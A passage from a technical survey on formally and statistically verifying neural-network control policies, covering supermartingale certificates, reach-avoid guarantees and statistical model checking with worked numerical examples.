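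MOSAIC creates new boxes at every step, so it runs out of time after seven steps. Gracia and Lahijanian use the same fixed regions at every step, so a longer horizon needs no additional states. Their specification has no time limit and requires the system to eventually reach a target, avoiding failure until then. However, the number of regions grows with the number of variables. With 20 intervals per variable, a system with two variables has 400 regions, one with four has 160,000 and one with six has 64 million.

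Their method designs a controller by choosing the best action for each region, whereas MOSAIC checks an existing network. To apply the abstraction to a trained network, an engineer would have to bound the network's outputs over each region, then use those bounds in the reachability calculation. The result would cover the network itself, but any looseness in the output bounds would make the result looser too.

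Tools for solving interval MDPs have become easier to obtain. In 2022, Bacci and Parker had to use an extension of PRISM for robust value iteration. *Temporal Logic Control of Nonlinear Stochastic Systems with Online Performance Optimization* (2026) lists robust value iteration as a feature of both PRISM and Storm. Better solver availability alone would not have extended the horizons in the 2022 experiments, because building the abstraction took most of the time.

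Over an unlimited horizon, it matters whether a transition's probability interval contains both zero and positive values. If the failure probability at each step lies in [0, 0.1], the system might never fail, or it might fail at a constant rate and therefore almost certainly fail eventually. The upper bound on the probability of failure is 0.271 over three steps but 1 over unlimited time. *Automata-Theoretic Verification of Interval Markov Decision Processes* (2026) shows that, when intervals are estimated from samples, enough data can settle whether each transition is impossible or has a positive probability.

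Long horizons remain difficult for trained networks. In their 2026 survey, Marzari and colleagues list only three methods that cover more than one step.

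## Certificates that bound failure over unbounded time

MOSAIC follows the system forward from its initial states, which limits it to short horizons. A certificate, which is a function that assigns a number to every state, avoids this limit. If the function passes a one-step check at every state, it bounds the probability that the policy ever fails. For systems without randomness, an invariant also gives a guarantee over unbounded time.

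### A score that does not rise on average

Let $s'$ be the random state that follows $s$ under the policy. A supermartingale certificate is a function $V$ with three properties:

- $V(s) \geq 0$ for every state;
- $V(s) \geq 1$ for every failure state;
- $\mathbb{E}[V(s') \mid s] \leq V(s)$ for every other state.

The name comes from probability theory, where a supermartingale is a random sequence whose expected next value never exceeds its current value. $V$ works like a risk score that can rise on a single step but not on average.

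The probability of ever failing from a state $s_0$ is at most $V(s_0)$. If we freeze each run at its first failure state, its score stays the same from then on, so the average score after $n$ steps is still at most $V(s_0)$. Failed runs score at least 1 and all others at least 0, so the average is at least the fraction of runs that have failed. Therefore $P_n(s_0) \leq V(s_0)$. This bound does not depend on $n$, so it holds for every horizon and also for unlimited time.

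This is a case of Ville's inequality, which states that for any non-negative supermartingale $X_0, X_1, \ldots$ and any $\lambda > 0$,

$$\Pr\Big(\sup_{t \geq 0} X_t \geq \lambda\Big) \leq \frac{\mathbb{E}[X_0]}{\lambda}.$$

Suppose someone walks near a cliff. Each step takes her one metre away from it with probability 0.6 and one metre towards it with probability 0.4, and she falls if her distance $x$ reaches 0. Take $V(x) = (2/3)^x$, which is 1 at the cliff. At any other distance, its expected next value is

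$$0.6 \left(\tfrac{2}{3}\right)^{x+1} + 0.4 \left(\tfrac{2}{3}\right)^{x-1} = \left(\tfrac{2}{3}\right)^{x}(0.4 + 0.6) = V(x).$$

From a distance of 10 m, the probability of ever falling is therefore at most $(2/3)^{10} \approx 0.017$, and in this example the bound is exact.

Some other functions work but give weaker bounds. With $V(x) = 0.8^x$, the expected value falls by 2% per step, and the bound from 10 m is 0.107. The function $0.5^x$ is not a certificate because its expected value rises by 10% per step, so the bound of 0.001 it would give is not valid.

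### Systems that are certain to fail

No certificate can give a useful bound for a system that fails with probability 0.001 at every step regardless of its actions. If $v$ is the score of its working state, the third condition requires $0.001 \times 1 + 0.999v \leq v$, so $v$ must be at least 1. A bound of 1 is correct, because the system eventually fails with probability 1.

The walk has the same problem if a wall stops her from going further than 20 m. From anywhere in that range, she has a small but positive probability of walking straight over the cliff, and she has unlimited time to do so. The function $(2/3)^x$ fails the check at the wall, where its expected value rises by 20%. A small drone in a strong wind may be in a similar position, because if there is no limit on how strong a gust can be, one will eventually crash it.

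An engineer can still get a bound over a finite horizon by allowing the expected score to rise by at most $c$ per step. The argument above then gives

$$P_k(s_0) \leq V(s_0) + ck.$$

For the system with constant risk, she can set $V$ to 0 in the working state and $c$ to 0.001. The bound over 100 steps is then 0.1, the same as the union bound. For the walk with a wall, $c$ is about 0.00006, so the bound from 10 m is 0.023 over 100 steps and 0.077 over 1,000.

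It is easy to overlook this limit when designing a certificate. *Supermartingale Certificates for Parametric MDPs* (2026) cites a 2023 paper by So, Clark and Fan, which argues that the almost-sure safety guarantees of one family of stochastic barrier functions do not hold. ("Almost sure" means with probability 1.)

### From barrier certificates to neural networks

*A Framework for Worst-Case and Stochastic Safety Verification Using Barrier Certificates* (Prajna, Jadbabaie and Pappas, 2007) used functions of this kind to verify continuous systems and hybrid systems, which combine continuous motion with discrete switches. A barrier certificate proves that no run from the initial set enters the unsafe region if the system has no randomness, and gives an upper bound on the probability that a run does if the system is random. Neither result requires computing the reachable states.

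The function is hard to find. Early methods used convex optimisation to search for polynomials, so they only worked for systems with polynomial equations. A policy network does not have this form. In *Stability Verification in Stochastic Control Systems via Neural Network Supermartingales*, Lechner, Žikelić and colleagues (2021) instead trained a second neural network as the certificate.

Lechner and colleagues used a ranking supermartingale to prove that a system returns to a safe region and stays there. This is a non-negative function whose expected value falls by at least a fixed amount $\epsilon > 0$ at every step outside the region. Chakarov and Sankaranarayanan introduced it in 2013 to prove that randomised programs terminate. The expected value cannot keep falling forever without becoming negative, so the system reaches the region with probability 1. Lechner and colleagues assume that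 the system cannot leave the region once inside.

The same function limits how long the system takes to arrive. If $T$ is the arrival time, then

$$\mathbb{E}[T] \leq \frac{V(s_0)}{\epsilon}, \qquad \Pr(T \geq t) \leq \frac{V(s_0)}{\epsilon t}.$$

In the cliff example, suppose the walk ends when she reaches 20 m or falls. The function $20 - x$ falls by 0.2 per step on average, so from 10 m the walk lasts at most 50 steps on average, and it lasts 500 steps or more with probability at most 0.1. Lechner and colleagues also give a bound that shrinks exponentially with $t$, which lowers the 0.1 to 0.004. (They state it in terms of how far the state can move in one step, but the proof needs a limit on how much $V$ can change.)

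They tested the method on two policies, one controlling a linear system and the other a pendulum. Each policy had two hidden layers of 128 neurons, and each system had two state variables and random noise. The method proved that both policies stabilise their systems.

### Reaching a target without failing

A ranking supermartingale shows that the system arrives but not that it avoids failure on the way. Žikelić, Lechner and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Control Policies for Stochastic Systems with Reach-avoid Guarantees*, combined the two requirements in a reach-avoid supermartingale, or RASM. Let $X_0$ be the set of initial states, $X_u$ the unsafe states, $X_t$ the target and $p < 1$ the required probability of success. A RASM is a continuous function $V$ that satisfies four conditions:

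- $V(x) \geq 0$ for every state;
- $V(x) \leq 1$ for every initial state;
- $V(x) \geq 1/(1-p)$ for every unsafe state;
- there is an $\epsilon > 0$ such that $\mathbb{E}[V(x')] \leq V(x) - \epsilon$ for every state outside the target with $V(x) \leq 1/(1-p)$.

If such a function exists, then from every initial state, with probability at least $p$, the system reaches the target without first entering the unsafe set. The proof freezes a run when it reaches the target or when its score reaches $1/(1-p)$. The steady decrease by $\epsilon$ ensures that one of the two eventually happens. By Ville's inequality, a score that starts at 1 or less reaches $1/(1-p)$ with probability at most $1-p$, and all other runs reach the target.

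For the walk from 10 m with a target at 20 m, we can use $0.7^x$, whose expected value falls by about 0.9% per step, but not $(2/3)^x$, whose expected value stays constant. Scaled to equal 1 at 10 m, $0.7^x$ becomes 35.4 at the cliff, and solving $1/(1-p) = 35.4$ gives a success probability of at least 97.2%.

The guarantee ends once the system reaches the target, so a pendulum could swing upright and then fall over without violating it. The engineer therefore has to choose a target where the system will stay or where another guarantee applies. *Compositional Policy Learning in Stochastic Control Systems with Formal Guarantees* (2023) combines policies for smaller tasks into policies for larger ones. If one policy reaches a first target with probability 0.99, and a second policy reaches the final target from anywhere in the first with probability 0.99, the whole task succeeds with probability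 at least 0.98.

If there is no target and the only aim is to avoid failure, $\epsilon$ has to be 0, and the conditions become those of Prajna and colleagues.

### A learner and a verifier

Žikelić and colleagues find the certificate by running a learner and a verifier in a loop. The learner trains a network $V$ to satisfy the conditions, and the verifier checks whether it does. If the check fails at some states, the verifier returns them as counterexamples and the learner trains on them. The loop repeats until the verifier proves that $V$ satisfies the conditions. If time runs out first, the answer is "unknown".

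The learner penalises $V$ wherever it breaks a condition. For the last condition, the learner estimates the expected next score by averaging over random samples of the noise. The final layer of $V$ cannot output a negative number, so the first condition always holds. The learner can also adjust the policy along with the certificate, in which case the guarantee covers only the adjusted policy.

The verifier divides the noise into ranges, as Gracia and Lahijanian do, and averages upper bounds on the next score, weighted by the probabilities of the ranges. If four equally likely ranges have upper bounds of 1.0, 1.2, 1.4 and 2.0, the expected next score is at most 1.4. The verifier uses this bound because a sample average would not be sound. Calculating the bound requires a known noise distribution.

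### From a grid to every state

The verifier can only check finitely many states, so it uses a grid and a limit on how quickly the functions change. A number $L$ is a Lipschitz constant of a function if changing the input by some distance changes the output by at most $L$ times that distance. Distance means the sum of the absolute differences in each variable. Let $L_f$, $L_\pi$ and $L_V$ be Lipschitz constants of the system's equations, the policy and the certificate.

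Suppose that every state $x$ is within a distance $\tau$ of some grid point $\tilde{x}$. The policy's actions at the two points differ by at most $L_\pi \tau$, so for the same noise their next states differ by at most $L_f(1 + L_\pi)\tau$. The expected next scores then differ by at most $L_V L_f (1+L_\pi)\tau$, and the present scores by at most $L_V \tau$. The verifier adds the two margins together and checks at each grid point that

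$$\mathbb{E}[V(\tilde{x}')] < V(\tilde{x}) - \tau K, \qquad K = L_V\big(L_f(L_\pi + 1) + 1\big).$$

If this holds at a grid point, the expected score also falls at every state within $\tau$ of it. Because the grid is finite, the smallest decrease among its points gives a single $\epsilon$ for the whole state space. The conditions on initial and unsafe states are easier to check, because interval arithmetic can bound $V$ over each cell of the grid.

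For example, if $L_f = L_\pi = 1$ and $L_V = 10$, then $K = 30$. If the expected score falls by just over 0.3 at each grid point, $\tau$ can be 0.01. When each state variable ranges over an interval of length 2, the grid needs about 40,000 points for two variables, 27 million for three and 26 billion for four. Halving $L_V$ would allow a coarser grid if the expected decrease stayed the same, so the learner also penalises large Lipschitz constants.

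### The first reach-avoid guarantees

Žikelić and colleagues ran the loop for up to three hours on a linear system with two state variables, a pendulum and a collision avoidance task. They compared it with a simpler method that first trains a ranking supermartingale, then calculates a success probability from its values on the unsafe states.

| Task | Ranking supermartingale | RASM |
|---|---|---|
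| Linear system | 83.4% | 93.3% |
| Pendulum | 47.9% | 92.1% |
| Collision avoidance | Failed | 90.4% |

A ranking supermartingale need not take high values on unsafe states, so the bound it gives can be poor even for a good policy.

In a second experiment, the researchers started from policies with little training. When they kept the policies fixed and trained only the certificate, the method failed on all three tasks. When the learner could also change the policy, the method proved success probabilities of 96.7% for the linear system and 80.9% for collision avoidance, but still failed on the pendulum. The method was therefore better at producing a policy with a guarantee than at verifying an existing one.

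Even a bound of 93% allows failure in 7% of runs, which would be far too many for a vehicle. Higher probabilities were difficult because the score has to rise from 1 to $1/(1-p)$ between the initial and the unsafe states. If the smallest distance between these sets is $d$, then

$$L_V \geq \frac{1}{d}\left(\frac{1}{1-p} - 1\right).$$

With $d = 0.5$, the Lipschitz constant must be at least 18 for a success probability of 90%, and about two million for 99.9999%.

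### Logarithmic certificates

Badings, Koops and colleagues (2024), in *Policy Verification in Stochastic Dynamical Systems Using Logarithmic Neural Certificates*, solved this problem by training the network to output the logarithm of the score. The conditions become $V(x) \leq 0$ on initial states, $V(x) \geq \log\frac{1}{1-p}$ on unsafe states, and

$$\log \mathbb{E}\big[e^{V(x')}\big] \leq V(x) - \epsilon$$

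wherever the original conditions require a decrease. If $V$ satisfies them, $e^V$ is a RASM, so the guarantee is the same. With $d = 0.5$ and $p = 99.9999\%$, the minimum Lipschitz constant falls from about two million to 28. The walk shows why this is easier to learn. The score $0.7^x$ is a steep curve near the cliff, while its logarithm is a straight line.

The check can also use a coarser grid, because the margin $\tau K$ now applies to the logarithm. In an example with $p = 99.99\%$, the grid can be more than 60 times coarser in each dimension, which means at least 3,600 times fewer points for two state variables.

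Badings and colleagues also found a better way to compute Lipschitz constants. The usual bound for a network multiplies together the most that each layer can amplify a change. They illustrate the problem with a small ReLU network:

$$g(x_1, x_2) = \text{ReLU}(4x_1 - x_2) + 2\,\text{ReLU}(-x_1 + x_2).$$

The first layer can amplify a change fivefold and the second twofold, so the usual bound is their product, 10. But most of the first layer's amplification is in the neuron that the second layer doesn't amplify. Weighting each neuron's amplification by its effect on the output gives a bound of $4 \times 1 + 1 \times 2 = 6$.

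The bound improves further because $\text{ReLU}(z) = z/2 + |z|/2$. In the linear half, the two paths from $x_1$ to the output have opposite signs and partly cancel, leaving $4 - 2 = 2$. The average of 2 and 6 is 4, the exact Lipschitz constant of this network. The calculation took 0.2 seconds in the experiments, while a competing tool usually needed more than 100 seconds to find a better bound.

For comparison, Badings and colleagues implemented the earlier verifier in their own code. They ran each test ten times with a 30-minute limit and counted the test as successful if at least eight runs finished. The table shows the highest success probability each method proved and its average running time.

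| Task | State variables | Earlier method | Logarithmic method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear system | 2 | 99.9% in 699 s | 99.9999% in 42 s |
| Linear system, harder layout | 2 | None | 99.9999% in 175 s |
| Pendulum | 2 | 80% in 721 s | 99.9999% in 137 s |
| Collision avoidance | 2 | 80% in 252 s | 99.9999% in 137 s |
| Larger linear system | 3 | None at 90% or above | 99.9999% in 454 s |
| Planar robot | 3 | None | 99.99% in 400 s |

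With the logarithmic method, a stricter requirement takes little extra time. The pendulum task took 77 seconds for an 80% guarantee and 137 seconds for a 99.9999% guarantee. The number of state variables affects the time much more. On a task with four, the method proved a 99.99% guarantee within 90 minutes, but in only five of ten runs.

The researchers had trained the policies in these results to have small Lipschitz constants. They also tried policies trained without this preparation, using four standard algorithms and three lengths of training. The target was 99.9999%. On the pendulum, one setting of the learner failed for five of the twelve combinations of algorithm and training length. Another setting succeeded for all twelve but failed for four combinations on other tasks. An engineer with a new system should therefore expect to spend some time on tuning.

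### Requirements on infinite runs

Some requirements must be met again and again, forever. For example, a delivery robot may have to return to its charger every time its battery runs low. *Stochastic Omega-Regular Verification and Control with Supermartingales* (Abate, Giacobbe and Roy, 2024) extended certificates to omega-regular properties, a broad class of requirements on infinite runs that includes this one.

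They express each requirement with pairs of sets $(A, B)$. A run satisfies a pair if it visits $A$ only finitely often or visits $B$ infinitely often. For the robot, $A$ could be the states in which the battery is low and $B$ the states in which it is charging. The certificate is a non-negative function $V$ with constants $\epsilon, M > 0$ such that

$$\mathbb{E}[V(x')] \leq V(x) - \epsilon\,\mathbf{1}_{A \setminus B}(x) + M\,\mathbf{1}_B(x),$$

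where $\mathbf{1}_S(x)$ is 1 if $x$ is in $S$ and 0 otherwise. The expected score must fall when the battery is low and the robot is not charging. It may rise by up to $M$ when the robot charges, and may not rise at any other time. If low-battery states kept occurring without any further charging, the score would have to fall forever, which is impossible for a non-negative function.

One of their examples starts at $x = 100$ and follows $x' = \kappa x + w$, where $w$ is random noise between −0.1 and 0.1. The system must settle between −1 and 1 without first going below −1. With $\kappa = 0.5$, the score $x+1$ falls by at least 0.5 per step on average until the system settles. A separate invariant shows that $x$ never goes below −0.2. The noise is so small that the system always enters this range at step 7.

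Abate and colleagues use a constraint solver to find the policy, the certificate and the invariant together. The user must choose a form, such as piecewise linear functions, for all three in advance. Their policies are formulas with a few adjustable numbers, like $\kappa$, and the guarantee covers only requirements that hold with probability 1. *Supermartingale Certificates for Quantitative Omega-regular Verification and Control* (2025) extends the approach to probabilities below 1. *A Hierarchy of Supermartingales for ω-Regular Verification* (2025) organises the certificates for these requirements into a hierarchy.

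### Objections and replies

Lechner and colleagues acknowledge that the number of grid points grows exponentially with the number of state variables, and suggest using a finer grid only where needed. Badings and colleagues do this by splitting only the cells that fail the check. If the candidate breaks a condition at a grid point, no finer grid can help, so they return the point to the learner. This made three variables practical, but four are still difficult, and many robots have a dozen or more. Abstraction has the same problem.

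*Runtime Monitoring of Supermartingale Certificates* (2026) considers certificates that a monitor checks while the system runs. A monitor could avoid the grid because it only has to check the states the system visits. But these checks prove nothing in advance about the states later runs will visit.

Another objection is that the noise distribution has to be known. If the probability of stepping away from the cliff is 0.55 instead of 0.6, the probability of falling from 10 m is 0.134, almost eight times the certified 0.017. An engineer who is unsure of the exact value might prefer a certificate with some slack, such as $0.8^x$, which gives a weaker bound of 0.107 but remains valid as long as the probability of stepping away is at least 0.556. *Supermartingale Certificates for Parametric MDPs* addresses the problem more generally, for models whose transition probabilities depend on parameters.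 Badings and colleagues leave robustness to errors in the system's equations to future work.

Like a failed reachability proof, a failed search for a certificate does not show that the policy is unsafe. In principle, a certificate always exists, because the true failure probability is itself a supermartingale certificate. It is 1 on failure states and equals its expected value at the next state everywhere else. It is also the smallest certificate, since every certificate is an upper bound on it. Reinforcement learning already trains networks to estimate functions of this kind, called value functions, and *Value Functions as Supermartingale Certificates* (2026) explores the connection.

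In practice, the true failure probability may have a shape that a small network cannot represent or that the grid check cannot confirm. The search of Abate and colleagues is more conclusive because it finds a polynomial certificate of a chosen degree if one exists, although there may still be one of a higher degree if it fails. *Complete ω-Regular Supermartingale Certificates* (2026) addresses whether a certificate exists whenever the requirement holds. Even if one does, a learner may not find it within three hours. If the search fails, an engineer can run the policy many times and count the failures to see whether it is unsafe.

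## Statistical guarantees from sampled runs

An engineer can also derive a guarantee through statistical model checking, which means simulating many independent runs of the policy, counting the failures, and inferring a bound on the failure probability at a stated confidence level. This requires a simulator, but not the network's weights or the environment's equations. The policy must stay fixed during the test, and each run must start from a state drawn from the same distribution.

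### How many clean runs are enough

Suppose she wants to claim that the failure probability is at most $p_0$. If it is actually higher, $n$ runs all succeed with probability below $(1-p_0)^n$. She therefore chooses $n$ so that this number is at most $\beta$, the chance of a wrong claim that she is willing to accept:

$$(1-p_0)^n \leq \beta, \quad\text{so}\quad n \geq \frac{\ln \beta}{\ln(1-p_0)}.$$

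A tester needs 2,995 runs without a failure to show with 95% confidence ($\beta = 0.05$) that the failure probability is at most $p_0 = 0.001$. For a bound of one in a million, the tester needs about three million.

This test often rejects policies that meet the limit. A policy with a failure probability of 0.0005, half the limit, passes only 22% of the time, and one with a failure probability of 0.0001 passes 74% of the time. If she decides in advance to allow one failure, the test takes 4,742 runs, and the policy with a failure probability of 0.0001 passes 92% of the time.

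A tester must choose the number of runs and the number of failures allowed before seeing any results. Suppose she plans 2,995 runs with no failures allowed, sees one failure, and then extends the test to 4,742 runs with one failure allowed. A policy with a failure probability just over 0.001 would pass this procedure about 7.6% of the time, so her confidence is below 95%.

### Estimating the failure probability

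If the engineer wants an estimate instead of a pass or a fail, she can use the observed fraction of failures, $\hat p$. Okamoto proved in 1959 that $\hat p$ exceeds the true value $p$ by $\varepsilon$ or more with probability at most $e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}$. The same limit applies to an error in the other direction, so by the union bound

$$\Pr(|\hat p - p| \geq \varepsilon) \leq 2e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}.$$

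Setting the right side to at most $\beta$ gives

$$n \geq \frac{\ln(2/\beta)}{2\varepsilon^2}.$$

Okamoto's inequality requires 18,445 runs for an error of 0.01 at 95% confidence. *Sound Statistical Model Checking for Probabilities and Expected Rewards (extended version)* (Budde, Hartmanns and colleagues, 2024) recommends the Clopper-Pearson interval instead, which uses the exact binomial distribution and needs at most 9,701 runs for the same precision. The difference is much larger for small probabilities. After 2,995 runs without a failure, Okamoto's inequality only shows that the failure probability is below 0.022, while the exact calculation gives a bound of 0.001.

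Budde and colleagues call a statistical method sound if its intervals contain the true value at least as often as the stated confidence level, whatever the true value is. The textbook interval based on the normal distribution is not sound. Its width depends on the variation in the sample, so if no run fails, the interval shrinks to the single point 0. With a true failure probability of 0.001, this happens in 61% of tests with 500 runs. In an example with a rare, very large reward, Budde and colleagues found that a nominal 95% interval contained the true value only 39% of the time.

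Many tools nevertheless use unsound methods by default. When the user fixes the number of runs, five of the eight tools that support this setting use a sound method for probabilities. When the user fixes the error instead, only two of ten do. PRISM's default, based on Student's t-distribution, is unsound in both cases. Several tools also check after every run whether the interval is narrow enough and stop when it is. This can make even the Clopper-Pearson interval unsound, because the number of runs then depends on their results, as it would if the engineer extended her test after a failure.

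### Keeping the best of several policies

Training usually produces many checkpoints, which are copies of the network saved at different stages. Suppose an engineer tests 20 of them with 2,995 runs each and keeps one that never failed. If all 20 have a failure probability just over 0.001, each passes with probability 0.05, so at least one passes with probability

$$1 - 0.95^{20} = 0.64.$$

She would then probably certify a policy that doesn't meet the limit, although each test on its own was correct.

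The union bound solves this problem. If each test has an error probability of at most $0.05/20 = 0.0025$, the probability that any unacceptable checkpoint passes is at most 0.05. Each checkpoint then needs 5,989 clean runs, about twice as many as before, or 119,780 runs for all 20.

Separating selection from certification usually takes far fewer runs than certifying every checkpoint. A developer with 20 checkpoints could compare them on 1,000 runs each, choose one, and test it on 2,995 fresh runs, for a total of 22,995. The confidence level is correct because the fresh runs played no part in the choice. If the chosen checkpoint fails and she moves on to the next, she is selecting again and has to divide the error probability between the tests.

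The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) similarly warns against repeatedly tuning on the final evaluation scenarios. It adds that a new random seed may not be enough. For example, engineers who tuned a traffic controller on one rush-hour pattern should also evaluate it on different ones.

### Deep statistical model checking

Gros, Hermanns and colleagues applied the technique to neural policies in *Deep Statistical Model Checking* (2020). (Timo Gros is not the Gross who developed COOL-MC.) Their tool simulates an MDP and runs the network in each state to get the next action. Like COOL-MC, it analyses the Markov chain that the policy induces, but it samples runs instead of building the chain. *A Review of Validation and Verification of Neural Network-based Policies* (2023) points out that the tool still requires a formal, executable model of the task.

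In *Analyzing neural network behavior through deep statistical model checking*, Gros, Hermanns and colleagues (2022) report experiments on Racetrack, a game in which a car must cross a grid to a goal line without hitting a wall. At each step, the policy changes the car's velocity by at most one unit in each direction. The track is slippery, so with probability 0.2 the car keeps its old velocity regardless of the action. The policies are neural networks with two hidden layers of 64 neurons.

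The researchers estimated the failure probability separately for each cell of a map, with the car starting at rest in that cell. They set the error to 0.01 and the confidence level to 95%. On the smallest map, the crash probability was mostly below 0.1. On the two larger maps, it exceeded 0.5 over sizable areas, even though the researchers had chosen the networks with the highest returns.

The maps also showed problems that were not visible in the training curve. On one track, the average return rose slightly between 70,000 and 90,000 training episodes, but the probability of reaching the goal fell below 0.25 in an area near the start. On a ring-shaped track, a policy trained only from the starting line never learned to drive through the upper half because it had first learned a route through the lower half.

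A poor result may be due to the task rather than the policy. To distinguish the two, Gros and colleagues raised the probability that an action has no effect to 0.5 and used a probabilistic model checker to compute the best achievable result. Even the optimal policy could not always reach the goal. The network matched the optimal policy only near the goal line, so much of the risk elsewhere was avoidable.

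The method handled models of almost 150 million states, whereas COOL-MC ran out of capacity at about three million on its grid task. As the map grew, the number of runs per cell hardly increased, but the runs became longer, so the time per cell grew linearly. Because there were many cells to test, the whole scalability study took 158,377 processing hours, or about 18 years on a single machine.

Policies of middling quality took the longest to check. If a policy nearly always crashes or nearly always succeeds, its outcomes vary little between runs, so its failure probability $p$ is easy to estimate. The variance of a single outcome is $p(1-p)$, which is largest at $p = 0.5$.

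The confidence level applies to each cell separately. If a map has 500 free cells, on average up to 25 estimates could be off by more than 0.01. For all 500 to be within 0.01 at once with 95% confidence, Okamoto's inequality and the union bound require 49,518 runs per cell, 2.7 times as many as for a single cell.

Researchers have also applied statistical model checking to systems with continuous states. Zarei, Wang and Pajic (2020), in *Statistical Verification of Learning-Based Cyber-Physical Systems*, used it on learned controllers for a car on a hill, a two-legged robot and a magnetic levitation system.

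### Tests that guide training

Since the tests show where a policy is weak, they can also direct its training. Gros, Groß and colleagues (2023), in *DSMC Evaluation Stages*, paused training every 10,000 episodes to test the policy from each region of the map. They then either started more episodes in the weak regions or reused experience from those regions more often. On Racetrack, this reduced the variance of the return between cells by up to about 40%. However, the reported figures are for the best of several policies trained with each method.

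That method needs initial states spread over the whole map. *Safe Reinforcement Learning Through Regret and State Restorations in Evaluation Stages* (Gros, Müller and colleagues, 2025) removes this requirement with RARE, a method that saves useful states from earlier episodes and restarts training from them. RARE concentrates on states where the policy performs well below the best result previously seen nearby. On one Racetrack map, it reached the goal with probability 0.74, compared with 0.5 for standard training and 0.65 for Go-Explore, an exploration method that also restarts from saved states. The main comparison averages only over agents that reached the goal, so a method that often fails to produce a working agent could still have a high average.

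Tests during training can be less precise than a final test. The error allowed in RARE was 0.05 during training and 0.01 at the end. By Okamoto's inequality, an error of 0.05 requires 738 runs, compared with 18,445 for an error of 0.01. The tests during training don't certify the final policy, because the weights change after those tests.

### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction gives each run a score and uses the scores of past runs to bound the score of the next run. Unlike a count of failures, these scores can distinguish a near miss from a comfortable success. *Formal Verification and Control with Conformal Prediction* (2024) surveys the uses of conformal prediction in verifying and controlling systems.

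Let $R_1, \ldots, R_n$ be the scores of the test runs and $R_{n+1}$ the score of a new run, with higher scores for more dangerous runs. Let $R_{(k)}$ be the $k$-th smallest of the first $n$ scores. If all $n+1$ scores are exchangeable, which means that every ordering of them is equally likely to occur, then

$$\Pr\big(R_{n+1} \leq R_{(k)}\big) \geq 1-\varepsilon, \qquad k = \lceil (n+1)(1-\varepsilon) \rceil,$$

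provided that $k \leq n$. The reason is that the new score is equally likely to take any place in the ranking of all $n+1$ scores. (If there are ties, the inequality still holds.) Independent runs from one distribution are exchangeable, but successive steps of the same run generally aren't, so a thousand runs of 200 steps provide a thousand scores and not 200,000.

For example, an engineer runs a robot 999 times and records its smallest distance from a wall in each run. She uses the negative of this distance as the score. For $\varepsilon = 0.01$, $k$ is 990, which corresponds to the tenth-smallest distance. If that distance is 0.4 m, she predicts that the robot will stay at least 0.4 m from the wall in the next run. Predictions made by this procedure are correct at least 99% of the time.

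The 99% is an average over possible sets of test runs as well as the new run, so an unlucky set can give a limit that later runs break more than 1% of the time. For continuous scores, the probability of breaking the limit exceeds about 1.6% in one test out of twenty. This figure is more useful to an engineer who will deploy the policy thousands of times after a single test, because it separates the risk (about 1.6%) from the confidence level (95%).

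### The scenario approach

Engineers may also want to adjust a few settings using the sampled runs and then obtain a guarantee for the adjusted system. The scenario approach, which formalises scenario optimisation, allows this for some problems. Suppose that the engineer chooses $d$ numbers to minimise a convex cost, and each of $N$ independent samples from one distribution adds a convex constraint on them. Let $\theta^*$ be the solution and $V(\theta^*)$ the probability that a new sample violates its constraint at $\theta^*$. If the problem always has exactly one solution, then

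$$\Pr\big(V(\theta^*) > \varepsilon\big) \leq \sum_{i=0}^{d-1} \binom{N}{i}\varepsilon^i(1-\varepsilon)^{N-i}.$$

The simplest use is to find the largest safety margin that held in every sampled run. The margin is the only adjustable number, so the right side is $(1-\varepsilon)^N$. After 2,995 runs, the engineer can state with 95% confidence that a new run has a probability of at most 0.001 of falling short of that margin. With two adjustable numbers, she needs 4,742 runs, the same number as a test that tolerates one failure, because the formulas are identical.

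This theorem doesn't cover training the network itself, which is not a convex problem. Even if it were, the formula would require about 5.9 million runs for a Racetrack network, because the network has 5,769 weights and biases.

### Rare failures

Gros and colleagues note that the number of runs needed may become very large when failures are rare. Importance sampling reduces this number by simulating an altered model in which failures are more common. Each failing run gets a weight equal to its probability in the real model divided by its probability in the altered one, and each safe run gets zero. The average weight is an unbiased estimate of the real failure probability, as long as the altered model can produce every run that fails in the real one.

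Suppose a motor sticks with probability 0.01 at each of three steps, and the run fails only if the motor sticks every time. The failure probability is one in a million. If the engineer raises the probability of sticking to 0.5, one run in eight fails, and each failing run has weight $(0.01/0.5)^3 = 0.000008$. The estimate is again one in a million, and 10,000 runs give a typical error of 2.6%. Ordinary simulation would need about 1.4 billion runs for the same precision.

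An estimate from the altered model can miss another kind of failure. Suppose the system also fails with probability 1 in 100,000 because a sensor stops working, and the engineer leaves that probability unchanged. About 90% of the time, 10,000 runs contain no sensor failure, so her estimate is still close to 1 in a million, while the true failure probability is eleven times higher.

To turn the estimate into a guarantee, she needs an upper limit on the weights so that she can apply Hoeffding's inequality, which generalises Okamoto's. If she can prove that the run fails only when the motor sticks three times, no failing run has a weight above 0.000008, and the upper bound at 95% confidence is about 1.1 in a million. If she can't exclude other failures, a run could fail without the motor ever sticking, and its weight would be $(0.99/0.5)^3 = 7.8$. The same 10,000 runs then give a much looser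 upper bound of 0.095.

Importance splitting leaves the probabilities unchanged. The engineer defines stages on the way to a failure, saves the states in which runs reach each stage, and starts new runs from them. If reaching the failure takes three steps, each with probability 0.01, then about 100 of every 10,000 runs complete each step. Multiplying the three fractions gives an estimate of one in a million from 30,000 runs. Runs that restart from the same saved state share a history, so the formulas for independent runs don't apply directly.

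Splitting works only if failures pass through the stages. In Gross's platelet model, about half of all stockouts occur without the stock first falling below five units, so they would skip low stock, the obvious choice of stage.

### An unsafe start that passes the test

The number of runs in these tests doesn't depend on the number of state variables. A robot with 50 joints needs the same 2,995 clean runs as a pendulum, whereas a grid or a set of boxes covering the robot's states would be far too large to compute. But the result applies to initial states drawn from a distribution, while MOSAIC and certificates cover every initial state in a set.

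Suppose a robot starts at a uniformly random point in a 10 m by 10 m room. The policy always fails from one 10 cm by 10 cm patch and never from anywhere else. The patch covers 0.01% of the room, so the failure probability is 0.0001, and the policy passes the test of 2,995 runs 74% of the time. If it passes, the engineer claims, correctly, that the failure probability for a random start is at most 0.001. But the worst-case failure probability, for a start inside the patch, is 1. If someone installs the charging station there and half of all runs begin in the patch, half of all runs will fail.

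A longer test would eventually find this patch but could miss a smaller one. Gros and colleagues tested a grid of starting points, which covers every start at rest in Racetrack because the game has finitely many cells. In a continuous room, a grid with points 50 cm apart could easily miss the patch. One of MOSAIC's boxes would include the patch, and MOSAIC would report a bound of 1 for that box if the horizon were long enough for the failure to occur.

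Guarantees over unlimited time are also hard to get from sampling, because every simulation has to stop. Gros and colleagues stopped each run after 10,000 steps. To bound the probability of ever failing, the engineer also has to show that a run that hasn't failed by the time it stops can't fail later, which requires some knowledge of the model.

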